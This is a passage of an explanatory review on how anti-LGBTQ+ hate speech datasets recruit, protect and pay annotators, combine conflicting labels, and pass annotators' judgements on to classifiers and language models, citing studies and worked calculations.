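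Published rules at least let other people see and dispute the choices behind a dataset. Vásquez and colleagues told annotators to give authors the benefit of the doubt if a tweet would be hostile from an outsider but harmless from an LGBT+ person. This helps keep reclaimed slurs from being labelled as hostile, but it also excuses some outsiders who use them as insults. The rule did not settle every case. One writer apologised for being too much of a *marica*, a slur for gay men, to bear pain. The tweet's final label was "LGBT+phobic", although a gay man could have written it as a joke about himself.

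Detailed guidelines also take time to learn. Pofcher and colleagues abandoned theirs after their pilot. Training might have made them workable, but it would have been expensive to train hundreds of people who each labelled only 30 comments.

### What a random sample leaves out

If 8% of a large pool of annotators are LGBTQ+ and a researcher picks annotators for each comment at random, the probability that none of *n* annotators is LGBTQ+ is (1 − 0.08)ⁿ. For three annotators, this is 0.92³, or about 0.78.

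| Annotators per comment | Comments with no LGBTQ+ annotator |
|---|---|
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 36 | 5% |

With three annotators per comment, LGBTQ+ people would form the majority on fewer than 2% of comments. Most comments would have no annotator from smaller groups. For example, if 1% of the pool were transgender, 97% of comments would have no transgender annotator.

Random recruitment is cheap, and it can estimate how the people in the pool react on average to a large set of comments. It is much worse at measuring reactions to a single comment, which Röttger and colleagues say takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. If half of all people find a comment hostile, a random sample of 100 will estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. The sample would include about eight LGBTQ+ people, and an estimate for their group based on those eight could be off by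 35 points.

### Quotas, in-group panels and trained experts

Quotas guarantee that every comment has LGBTQ+ annotators, but a researcher who wants an estimate for the whole population has to weight each group's labels by its share of that population. Suppose that 60% of LGBTQ+ people and 30% of others find a comment hostile. A sample with equal numbers of each would give an overall figure of 45%. If LGBTQ+ people are 8% of the population, the correct figure is 0.08 × 60 + 0.92 × 30, or about 32%.

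For comparing groups, the number of people in each quota matters more than the number of comments they label. If the share of comments that individual annotators label hostile has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the gap between two groups of six annotators has a standard error of about 7 points. The Mexican dataset therefore has too few annotators to measure a modest difference between the groups, although it is large enough to train a classifier.

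An all-LGBTQ+ panel gives the most information per label about how LGBTQ+ people read comments, but no comparison with non-LGBTQ+ annotators. It also takes longer to recruit, since finding three LGBTQ+ people in a pool where they are 8% means screening about 38 people on average. Goyal and colleagues paid an outside company to do this and argue that such panels are easier to expand than teams of activists or other experts, who are scarce and expensive.

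Trained experts are best at applying complicated rules. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues employed 20 people to write and label about 41,000 texts, many of them designed to fool a hate speech classifier. Each annotator had half a day of training, at least one individual session and a daily meeting while working. The researchers say they kept the team small because of the cost of training people and looking after their welfare.

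Even this training left individual habits in the data. A classifier did well on texts by the annotators whose work it was trained on, but substantially worse on texts by other members of the team. The annotators also wrote the texts, so some of that drop may come from their writing styles rather than their labelling. Expertise does not guarantee neutral labels either. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in language associated with white Americans.

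Quotas are the best starting point for most LGBTQ+ datasets because they let researchers test whether identity affects labels before deciding whose labels to use. A panel of LGBTQ+ annotators makes more sense when researchers specifically want to know how LGBTQ+ people react, as long as the panel is large enough to reveal disagreement among them.

### Does choosing annotators by identity take sides?

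Someone who opposes same-sex marriage might object that a panel of LGBTQ+ annotators builds one side's view into a classifier, which will then treat ordinary moral or religious disagreement as abuse. Some recruitment methods make this a serious objection, because people who join an LGBT+ society or volunteer for a project on homophobia may hold stronger political views than other LGBTQ+ people. Chakravarthi and colleagues also trained annotators with a video on whether being LGBT+ is "normal or abnormal". The sixteen annotators for *The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of Indian posts labelled for gender-based abuse, were all on the LGBTQIA+ spectrum, and most were active in research or activism on gender and sexuality.

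Goyal and colleagues reply that randomly recruited annotators also decide what counts as toxic. The usual datasets record the majority opinion of an average group of people, and researchers use those datasets to judge which classifier is best. The calculation above supports their argument, because when 78% of comments have no LGBTQ+ annotator, the labels mostly record what non-LGBTQ+ people think about comments that are not aimed at them.

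This shows that no pool of annotators is neutral, but not that LGBTQ+ annotators are right whenever the groups disagree. Goyal and colleagues accept that people can be biased against their own community. How much weight LGBTQ+ annotators' views deserve depends on the question. If a platform wants to know whether a comment is likely to drive LGBTQ+ people out of a discussion, their reactions are the most direct evidence available. If it is deciding whether to ban the comment, the rule also affects people who want to post it, and a panel's vote cannot settle how to balance the two groups' interests.

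Researchers can partly meet the objection by recruiting LGBTQ+ people with different politics, as Pofcher and colleagues did. Publishing each group's labels separately would also help, because users of a dataset could then see whose judgement a classifier reproduces.

### Consent, exposure and pay

Annotators who reveal their sexual orientation or gender identity take a risk that other annotators do not. Chakravarthi and colleagues had great difficulty finding Tamil-speaking annotators. Even Tamil speakers living in Europe and the United States did not want to be associated with the work because they feared people would assume they were LGBT+. More than 20 annotators left after completing two forms, partly because the subject was so sensitive. Those who stayed were probably more comfortable with the subject than most Tamil speakers, which may have affected the labels.

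The combined category "LGBT+ or ally" keeps readers from telling which annotators are LGBT+, but it also makes it impossible to compare LGBT+ annotators with allies. The researchers did, however, collect annotators' email addresses to stop people from filling in a form twice, and a list of addresses gathered through LGBT+ societies could put people in danger if it leaked.

Goyal and colleagues avoided holding such a list. The recruitment company knew who the annotators were, and the researchers received only labels under pseudonyms. They took four other precautions:

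- They told annotators that their identity determined which group they joined, and had the company explain that the labels were for research.
- They limited comments with a high toxicity score to 30% of the total.
- They gave annotators a chatroom where they could discuss the task and support one another.
- They obtained the company's assurance that it paid at least the local minimum wage.

These measures are sensible, but some are weak. The limit on toxic comments relied on Perspective, which can miss indirect hostility. Perspective gave the comment about gay priests a score of 0.44, below the threshold of 0.6, though most of the LGBTQ annotators found it toxic. The minimum wage is also a low standard for distressing work. Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour, nearly 50% more than the local living wage, including for training and meetings. Chakravarthi and colleagues paid their Indian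 annotators 300 rupees an hour, more than half the median daily salary they report for India.

In-group panels give the unpleasant work to the people the comments attack. About 42% of the Italian tweets had the majority label "hateful", so each of the three annotators read roughly 2,500 tweets expressing hatred of their own community. A larger panel would spread this burden and make the results depend less on a few people. The Mexican and Tamil projects let annotators leave at any time, which is necessary but protects them only once they are already uncomfortable.

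### What to publish with the labels

*MISO-BR* (2026), which describes a dataset of misogynistic texts in Brazilian Portuguese, treats annotators' identity and training as part of what defines a dataset. Only one of its three annotators was a woman, which the paper calls a real limitation. For comments about LGBTQ+ people, the equivalent information is annotators' sexual orientation and gender identity, ideally in enough detail to distinguish gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender annotators.

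Researchers can tell whether gay and straight annotators labelled the same tweet differently only if a dataset includes each person's labels, linked to a pseudonym and to the relevant characteristics. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) reports its annotators' sexual orientation as group totals while protecting their identities, so readers can judge how varied the group was but cannot compare its members' labels by orientation. The release by Goyal and colleagues includes all the individual labels. Vidgen and colleagues also published an ID number for each annotator, but their description of the team leaves out sexual orientation, even though more than 1,800 of the hateful texts target gay or transgender people.

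A pseudonym offers little protection in a small team. If a dataset has one non-binary annotator and describes that person's age and education, colleagues may recognise them. Researchers could publish the labels openly and give identity data only to people who agree to conditions. Veloso and colleagues already share 121 sentences that might be harmful only with people who contact them. Annotators should know before they start which details will become public, because nobody can withdraw a dataset once others have copied it.

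Some annotators will still prefer not to answer. In *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican video clips, most of the 16 annotators gave no information about whether they were LGBTQ+. A dataset should record these people as "not stated", since counting them as non-LGBTQ+ would make comparisons between the two groups less accurate. Others may want public credit. *The Uli Dataset* names all but one of its annotators as co-authors, and the other asked to remain anonymous. Letting each annotator choose whether to be named is better than setting one rule for everyone.

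The reasons for a label are also worth recording. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. If two people disagree about a tweet and cite different guidelines, the rules may need clarifying. If they cite the same one, they may understand the rule or the tweet differently. The words the Italian annotators highlighted could serve a similar purpose, but the published version merges the three people's selections into one.

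Information can also be lost when a dataset is reused. The organisers of a 2023 competition extended the dataset of comments collected by Chakravarthi and colleagues to more languages. According to *cantnlp@LT-EDI-2023* (2023), a paper by one of the competing teams, participants received no details of how annotators had labelled the data or how well they had agreed with each other.

### Using labels from another society

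A dataset that works well in one country may give misleading results in another, even when both use the same language. Wong (2024), in *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media*, trained classifiers on two sets of English texts. One was the English part of the YouTube comments collected by Chakravarthi and colleagues, which came largely from videos about LGBTQ+ issues in India. The other was a set of tweets found by searching for slurs and controversial topics and labeled by Mechanical Turk workers. Wong then ran both classifiers on tweets from 12 countries, including Ghana, India, Ireland, Malaysia and the United States.

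The cultural background of the training data influenced what the classifiers flagged. Collecting training data by searching for slurs also made a classifier more likely to rely on those words, so it could miss hostility expressed without them. Wong measured accuracy only on texts set aside from the two original datasets, so the results do not show which classifier was more accurate in a country such as Ghana. Testing that would require labels from Ghanaian annotators.

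Wong also describes an earlier test in which a classifier built on American data classified New Zealand tweets containing "bugger", "digger" and "stagger" as hateful or offensive. As a result, rural areas appeared to have more hate speech than the national average.

Annotators, like classifiers, can lack the cultural knowledge needed to understand a comment. Irish annotators labelled the English YouTube comments, and the researchers had to explain to them that Tamil speakers use the number 9 as an insult for LGBT+ people and that "sissy" in these comments was usually a polite word for "sister". Being LGBT+ did not give the annotators this knowledge. Wong describes the dataset as broadly South Asian in outlook, which fits the comments better than the annotators.

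Translation can remove all of a comment's hostility. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024) gives the example of an Italian tweet that called a man named Sala a *ricchione*, a southern Italian slur for gay men. The translation program mistranslated the word as if it were *ricco* and produced "rich man". An English-speaking annotator of any sexuality would have had no reason to label the translation hateful.

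## How can conflicting labels be combined?

Training a classifier usually requires one label or score per comment, so researchers have to combine several annotators' answers into one. The method they choose can determine the result. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, four of the five control annotators rated the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none of the five LGBTQ annotators did. The writer was probably worried about relatives' safety, although the earlier comment that would explain "the same fear" is missing.

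The table shows six methods applied to this comment. It assumes that 8% of the annotators in the pool are LGBTQ+, that 80% of non-LGBTQ+ annotators and no LGBTQ+ annotators find the comment toxic, and that every model predicts annotators' answers perfectly.

| Method | Information needed besides the labels | Result | Whose view decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None | Toxic | The larger group's |
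| Soft label | None | 0.74 toxic | That of whoever sets the threshold |
| In-group labels as the standard | Annotators' identities and the comment's target group | Not toxic | LGBTQ+ annotators' |
| One output per annotator | Who gave each label | 0.74 toxic, or "toxic" after a vote | The larger group's, if a vote follows |
| Jury learning | Who gave each label, and their identities | Toxic with four LGBTQ+ jurors out of 12, not toxic with five | That of whoever chooses the jury |
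| Predicting the target group's view | Annotators' identities and survey answers | Not toxic, if the model identifies the target group | LGBTQ+ annotators', as predicted |

The shares of 80% and 0% are imprecise because each group had only five annotators. The true share could be from about 38% to 96% in the control group and up to about 43% in the LGBTQ group. The comment was also among the 100 with the widest gaps, and such gaps tend to shrink when more people answer.

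### Majority vote

If a share *w* of the pool is LGBTQ+, the expected share of "toxic" labels is 0.8(1 − *w*), or about 74% when *w* is 8%. The expected share falls below half only when *w* exceeds 37.5%, which is nearly five times as high.

A panel of three annotators from this pool would call the comment toxic 83% of the time, and a panel of five 88% of the time, so hiring more people from the same pool makes a "toxic" verdict more likely. Although the method counts every annotator equally, an outvoted group has no effect on the label, however strongly its members agree.

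Majority labels can also contradict one another. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that two texts containing the same phrase may get opposite labels because different people read them. If two different panels of three labelled the comment about gay relatives, their majority labels would differ about 29% of the time. When they did, a classifier would have to learn from two identical texts with opposite labels.

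Majority voting works well when disagreement comes from carelessness. Suppose everyone would call a comment harmless after a careful reading, but each person clicks the wrong button 15% of the time. A majority of three is then wrong only 6% of the time, and a majority of five about 3%. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) accept this argument for tasks with a clear answer, where a lone dissenter was probably not paying attention. They object to majority voting when a text is offensive to some people and not to others.

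Dawid and Skene's calculation and the Rasch model allow for differences between annotators, but both still produce a single answer per comment.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each option, so the comment gets 0.74 instead of "toxic". Goyal and colleagues train their models on shares of this kind. Researchers usually fit the classifier by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for two options is

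*L* = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *q* is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic and *p* is the classifier's predicted probability. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to *p* to zero gives −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = *q*. The loss is smallest when the classifier predicts the annotators' split.

With a majority label, *q* is 1 and the loss is −log *p*, which keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01. With the soft label, the same prediction has a loss of 1.22, compared with 0.58 for a prediction of 0.74. Training on soft labels therefore penalizes near-certain predictions for comments that annotators disagreed on.

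However, a soft label records how many people disagreed but not which ones. In a pool with equal numbers of LGBTQ+ and other annotators, the comment would score 0.4. Another comment that 40% of each group found toxic would also score 0.4, although only the first divides the two groups. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that someone designing a classifier usually needs to know who disagrees and why.

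The share also depends on who is in the annotator pool, as much as a majority vote does. If only three people label each comment, the share can take only four values, so a soft label of 0.67 is a very rough estimate of how a larger group would divide.

### From a share to a decision

A platform can train a model on soft labels, but it still has to show or hide each comment. It could add a warning, show the comment to fewer people or ask a moderator to review it. The moderator must then decide, and the platform has to show or hide the comment in the meantime.

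Platforms usually decide whether to remove a comment by setting a threshold. A platform that removes comments scoring 0.5 or more would remove the comment about gay relatives, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would keep it. Both platforms have the same information about the comment but different policies.

A simple calculation shows what a threshold implies. Suppose keeping a comment does an amount of harm *b* to each reader who finds it toxic, and removing it does an amount *a* to each reader who does not. Removal does less harm overall when *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*a*, which means when

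*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A threshold of 0.5 treats wrongly removing a comment and wrongly keeping one as equally bad, while a threshold of 0.8 treats wrongful removal as four times as bad. The calculation also assumes that readers resemble the annotators. On a forum where half the readers are LGBTQ+, about 40% of readers would find the comment toxic. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 should therefore keep it, even though its annotators' score was 0.74.

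### In-group labels as the standard

Researchers can instead treat the target group's labels as correct, as Suvarna and colleagues did in *ModelCitizens*. This method requires knowing which group a comment concerns and which annotators belong to it. Researchers then take the majority or average of only those annotators' labels, which for this comment is "not toxic".

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for relying on the target group. Its members are the people a harmful statement would affect most, and they probably have the most relevant experience. The first reason is a judgement about whose reaction should count, so no measure of accuracy can confirm or refute it. The second can be wrong for a particular comment, for example one that uses slang the annotators do not know.

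Identifying the target group is sometimes difficult. Both Christian and gay annotators could claim to be the target of the ironic comment about loving one's neighbour. The method also needs a rule for disagreement within the group. If LGBTQ+ annotators decide by majority vote, the others could outvote transgender annotators on a comment about transgender people, just as non-LGBTQ+ annotators can outvote LGBTQ+ annotators in a general vote.

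### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues postpone the vote until after training. Their method requires a record of which annotator gave each label, but no information about who the annotators are. Like the basic model that Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tested, theirs combines a shared language model, here BERT, with a separate layer for each annotator. Training adjusts each annotator's layer using only the texts that person labelled, and adjusts the shared model using all the labels. For a new text, the model predicts the label each annotator would give.

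The researchers tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, which has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab and 86,529 labels from 18 annotators. They compared the majority of the predicted labels with the majority of the annotators' actual labels. The F1 score was 59.49 out of 100, against 57.32 for a model trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator took about seven times as long and scored 53.54, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

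The two main models disagreed about 1,945 posts, and the one with separate annotator layers was right about roughly 65% of them. Most of its advantage came from harmless posts that the other model had flagged, often because they contained slurs or names of social groups. But it also made errors. For example, it labelled as hateful a remark that being straight was starting to look like misconduct, although none of the post's annotators had.

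These scores measure how well the model predicts the majority label, so they are not evidence that outvoted annotators gain influence. Even if the model perfectly predicted every annotator's view of the comment about gay relatives, a majority vote over those predictions would still label it "toxic". Choosing how to combine the predictions is a value judgement, which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues leave open.

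The separate predictions are useful even without a vote, because their variance shows how divided the annotators are likely to be. It ranges from 0, when all the predictions match, to 0.25, when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, the variance averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when the model was wrong. With five LGBTQ and five control annotators, the comment about gay relatives would have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a platform could send it to a moderator.

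The method needs many labels per person. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts labelled for emotions by 82 people, it beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never used a particular label, so their layers had no examples of it to learn from. Among the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the method did better on four of the six emotions, though the two models' results overlapped considerably.

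### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes the choice of annotators explicit. The user specifies a jury, typically of 12, by characteristics such as gender, race or sexual orientation. A model predicts how individual annotators with those characteristics would rate a new comment. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the ratings within each, and takes the median jury's result.

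The model works like a film recommendation system. It combines numerical representations of the text, the annotator, and each group the annotator belongs to, so it can learn from similar annotators without treating them as identical.

If *k* of the 12 jurors are LGBTQ+ and the rest are not, the expected share of jurors who label the comment about gay relatives toxic is 0.8(12 − *k*)/12, which is 0.53 with four LGBTQ+ jurors and 0.47 with five. Gordon and colleagues describe a fictional website that reserves four seats for the group a news story concerns. On a story about LGBTQ+ rights, those four jurors would not change the verdict if the other eight were all non-LGBTQ+. If the other eight were drawn at random from a pool that is 16% LGBTQ+, as in Kumar and colleagues' survey, the expected share would drop to 0.45 and the comment would stay up.

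Gordon and colleagues tested the model on that survey's data. Its predictions of individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that made one prediction for all annotators. A version given only annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning individual habits.

The researchers also asked online moderators to design juries by gender, race and politics. On average, the 16 usable juries changed 13.6% of decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse. The changes were concentrated on comments that had divided the original annotators. A jury's composition therefore matters, but there was no agreed standard for judging whether the new decisions were better.

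Anyone who sees the jury's composition can see the value judgement behind it, which is an advantage over majority voting. But whoever chooses the jury has a great deal of power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a platform could blame its own decisions on the jury. They recommend publishing the composition and letting people try other juries. Small groups are another problem, because the same few people would fill their seats in jury after jury.

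### Predicting the target group's view

Fleisig and colleagues' method does not require users to choose a jury. One model predicts which group a comment may harm. Another predicts how individual annotators would rate the comment, based on their demographics and answers to a short survey about their experiences online. Together, the models predict how members of the target group would rate the comment.

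They used the same survey data as Gordon and colleagues. Including demographics and survey answers reduced the average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 points and improved predictions of the target group's average rating by 22%. Survey answers alone helped as much as demographics alone (both gave an error of 0.79). A researcher may therefore be able to predict ratings fairly well without asking people about their sexual orientation, but would still need to know who belongs to the target group to find out how it reacts.

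This method makes the same value judgement as treating in-group labels as correct, but its result depends on two predictions. The first model was trained to identify target groups using texts about social bias, many of them hostile, so it might not identify any group in a sympathetic comment about gay relatives. If it did identify gay people, the second model would still have to predict that they read the comment differently from most annotators. An error in either prediction would misrepresent the people whose view the method is supposed to recover.

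### Newer models and a shared test

Recent models are better at predicting individual annotators' labels, though the gains vary widely between tasks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition on learning with disagreements. Fifteen teams predicted either the split of labels for each text or the label each annotator would choose. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference. The previous competition, in 2023, included hate speech and misogyny.

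The organisers stopped using cross-entropy to score predictions of how annotators would split. If 80% of annotators call a comment toxic, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of about 0.50, which makes scores hard to compare between comments. For irony, they instead used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. In the 80% example, a prediction of 50% would score 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and a perfect one would score 0. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are.

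The three best teams all predicted individual labels first, then calculated the split from those predictions. The winning system gave a language model examples of how each annotator had labelled other texts. These examples improved its predictions considerably, while demographic information made almost no difference. On sarcasm, the system's average error was 16% of the scale's range, compared with 24% from always giving the most common rating. On irony, it got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, only slightly better than the 31.6% from always choosing the most common label.

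All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well these systems would predict a new LGBTQ+ annotator. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model contains several small networks, or "experts", and a selector that sends each input to two or three of them based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. This is meant to let different experts learn how different groups tend to judge text.

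This model predicted ratings in Kumar and colleagues' data more accurately than its competitors in every demographic category, including LGBTQ status, even though only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and testing. It did less well on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographics were weak predictors of people's ratings. Predicting more accurately how gay annotators rate a comment does not determine how much weight their ratings should have.

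### The line between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three of these approaches on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The annotators disagreed about nearly half the posts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which proposes grouping annotators by how much they agree, gives the dataset's overall agreement as 46%.

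Of the 950 test posts with disagreement, 405 (42.6%) were split between "hateful" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". If annotators had labelled posts at random, at the rates found among the majority labels, only about 24% of posts with disagreement would have been split this way. But "hateful" and "offensive" are neighbouring categories, and hasty annotators may also confuse neighbouring categories more often than opposite ones.

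Annotators disagreed about whether the comment about gay relatives was toxic at all, so in HateXplain it would more likely belong to the other 57.4% of disagreements, in which at least one person chose "normal".

| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts with unanimous labels | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on posts with disagreement | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
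| Predictions that match the outvoted annotator | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a hateful–offensive split | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot solve the problem and that researchers must change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures are weak support for this because they measure agreement with the majority label, so a model that correctly predicted the outvoted annotator's opinion would count as wrong. The majority label is also unstable when the vote is two to one. If two thirds of all annotators would call a post hateful, the majority of a new panel of three would call it hateful only 74% of the time.

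The other two measures are more informative. Neither alternative matched the outvoted annotators much more often, but both were less confident when they were wrong. The model with one output per annotator averaged its 106 predictions at the end, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this may have cancelled out minority views it had learned. They did not test jury learning because HateXplain has no information about annotators' identities.

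One of their proposals is to replace the three labels with a scale from 1 to 5. People would no longer have to choose between two categories, but they might still disagree. Xu and colleagues calculate an alpha of only 0.27 for the data from Kumar and colleagues, who used a five-point scale.

### Telling mistakes from points of view

Muhumuza and colleagues checked whether carelessness caused annotators to split between "hateful" and "offensive" by comparing the words they had highlighted. For each pair of annotators, they took the words that at least one had highlighted and calculated the proportion that both had. This overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

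The overlap suggests that people who disagreed had usually noticed the same words. It is weaker evidence that they had different standards, because people who highlighted a slur and then picked "hateful" or "offensive" on a whim would produce the same overlap.

Repeated labelling is a better test. Researchers show people some of the same comments again after a few weeks, without telling them, and count how often their labels change. If everyone has a settled opinion about each comment, and every label has the same chance *ε* of failing to match it, then two labels from one person for the same comment will differ with probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*). In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time, which corresponds to an *ε* of about 0.15.

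Two people with the same settled opinion would also disagree 25% of the time at this error rate. Gordon and colleagues found that annotators in Kumar and colleagues' survey disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was at least slightly toxic. If *s* is the share of pairs with different settled opinions, then

0.359 = 0.25(1 − *s*) + 0.75*s*

This gives an *s* of about 0.22. Carelessness would account for much of the disagreement, but roughly one pair in five would really see the comment differently. The estimate is only an illustration, because the 25% comes from other tasks and other annotators.

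The same error rate casts some doubt on whether the two groups really disagreed over the comment about gay relatives. If all ten annotators had considered it harmless, the chance that at least four in the control group and none in the LGBTQ group would mislabel it by mistake is about 1 in 1,100. Among 25,500 harmless comments, that would happen about 23 times, and Goyal and colleagues chose their examples from the most extreme cases. With an error rate of 5%, which is plausible for annotators who had passed a screening test, it would happen less than once on average.

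Asking the same people again would help show whether the four control annotators labeled the comment "toxic" by mistake or because they believed it was. If they had made mistakes, on average fewer than one of them would call it toxic a second time. If "toxic" was their settled opinion, three or four would, even with an error rate of 15%. Researchers would need to wait long enough for people to forget their first answers, and include some comments with obvious answers to identify anyone who gives every comment the same label.

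An annotator who gives the same answer twice may have misunderstood the text both times, for example by reading "fear for" as "fear of". The method used to create VariErr, one of the datasets that Leonardelli and colleagues used, can detect such cases. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, was valid.

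For the comment about gay relatives, a control annotator would read an explanation that the writer fears for the relatives' safety, and then reconsider the "toxic" label. If the annotator withdrew the label, that would suggest they had misread the comment; otherwise, it would suggest a real difference of opinion. The researchers should not reveal how many people gave each explanation, since some annotators might change their answer to agree with the majority.

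## What do classifiers and language models inherit?

A classifier trained on one group's labels reproduces part of that group's judgement, including its judgement of comments about LGBTQ+ people. It is hard to measure how much, because the labels used to test the classifier also come from annotators, and because the model makes some errors of its own. Language models can also label comments without such training. Recent ones label comments hateful more readily than most people do, though the difference is usually smaller for comments that target gay people. When researchers told older models to answer as a gay or straight person, the models did not label comments the way gay or straight people do.

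### One group's labels, another group's test

Goyal and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, a small language model, on the same news comments, using the control group's labels for one copy, the LGBTQ group's for another and the African American group's for the third. Any difference between the three must come from the labels or from chance in training.

The researchers compared the classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table includes Perspective, which was trained on far more data.

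| Classifier | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck, test cases for hate speech detectors | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Control labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| African American labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

On HateCheck, the classifier trained on LGBTQ labels would rank about 79 of 100 pairs correctly, and the one trained on control labels about 75. On Civil Comments, the classifier trained on control labels would do better, ranking 90 pairs correctly compared with 87 for the one trained on LGBTQ labels.

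Neither result shows which classifier is better in general, because a classification counts as correct when it matches the labels of the test's annotators. In the same study, only LGBTQ annotators rated the comment about "deviations from normal human behavior" toxic, and only control annotators rated the ironic comment about rejecting gay neighbours toxic. A classifier that scores the first comment higher has an AUC of 1 on this pair with the LGBTQ group's labels and 0 with the control group's.

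The labels in Civil Comments come from a general pool of annotators, so testing on them may favour a classifier trained on labels from similar people. Goyal and colleagues expect some classifier rankings to change if members of the groups under discussion relabelled such tests.

A match between training and test annotators cannot explain all the scores in the table. The classifier trained with LGBTQ labels scored highest on HateCheck, even though HateCheck's labels did not come from an LGBTQ panel. The classifier trained with African American labels scored higher than the control classifier on Civil Comments but lower on HateCheck. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the scores have no margins of error. A cleaner test would score all three classifiers on new comments labelled by all three groups, which would separate the effect of the training labels from that of the test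 labels.

### Labels from different parties

Pofcher and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 3 on labels from Democrats, Republicans and Independents, then ran all three on 150,000 new comments.

| Pair | Kappa between annotators | Kappa between models |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat and Independent | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrat and Republican | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republican and Independent | 0.396 | 0.573 |

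The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did. One would expect this if training averages out individual quirks and keeps the patterns that many annotators share. The annotators also worked on a selection of comments with many borderline cases, while the models worked on a random sample.

The Republican model still differed from the others, as Republican annotators had. It gave a positive label to a comment saying there was "nothing to be ashamed of" in transphobia, and a negative label to one opposing the ban on transgender soldiers. The other two models gave the opposite labels.

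The kappa of 0.670 between the Democratic and Independent models roughly indicates how much two models differ when their annotators have fairly similar views. If every model used the four labels about as often as the team's main classifier did, two models with a kappa of 0.670 would agree on about 87% of comments, and two with a kappa of 0.572 would agree on about 84%. Training on Republican labels would then change the outcome for only about three more comments in a hundred. Comparing two models trained on separate halves of one party's labels would give a better baseline.

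The team also trained one model on LGBTQ+ annotators' labels and another on non-LGBTQ+ annotators' labels. The second model classified comments as "irrelevant" more often, as non-LGBTQ+ annotators had. The researchers kept only comments labelled by both groups, so both models learned from the same comments. The gap between the models therefore cannot be due to an uneven spread of annotators over the three rounds of labelling, though this might explain part of the gap between the annotators. The researchers do not report the size of the gap between the models, so it may be small.

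Some errors don't come from one group's point of view. When the researchers checked 100 comments that their main classifier had labelled positive, they found that 16 were not, and most of these were hostile. The classifier also mistakenly labelled "Power and respect to her and all other biologically female athletes" as positive, though the warmly worded sentence deliberately leaves out transgender women. The classifier learned from majority labels, so it may have inherited a misreading that many annotators shared or failed to learn a distinction that they made.

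### Training on the target group's labels

Suvarna and colleagues tested existing tools against the labels of in-group annotators in *ModelCitizens*. Three moderation tools (Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard) matched these labels on an average of 63.6% of posts. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a general language model, by training it further on the in-group labels.

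| Model | LGBTQ+ posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.2% | 63.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 before fine-tuning | 53.0% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Answering "not toxic" every time | about 66% | about 60% |

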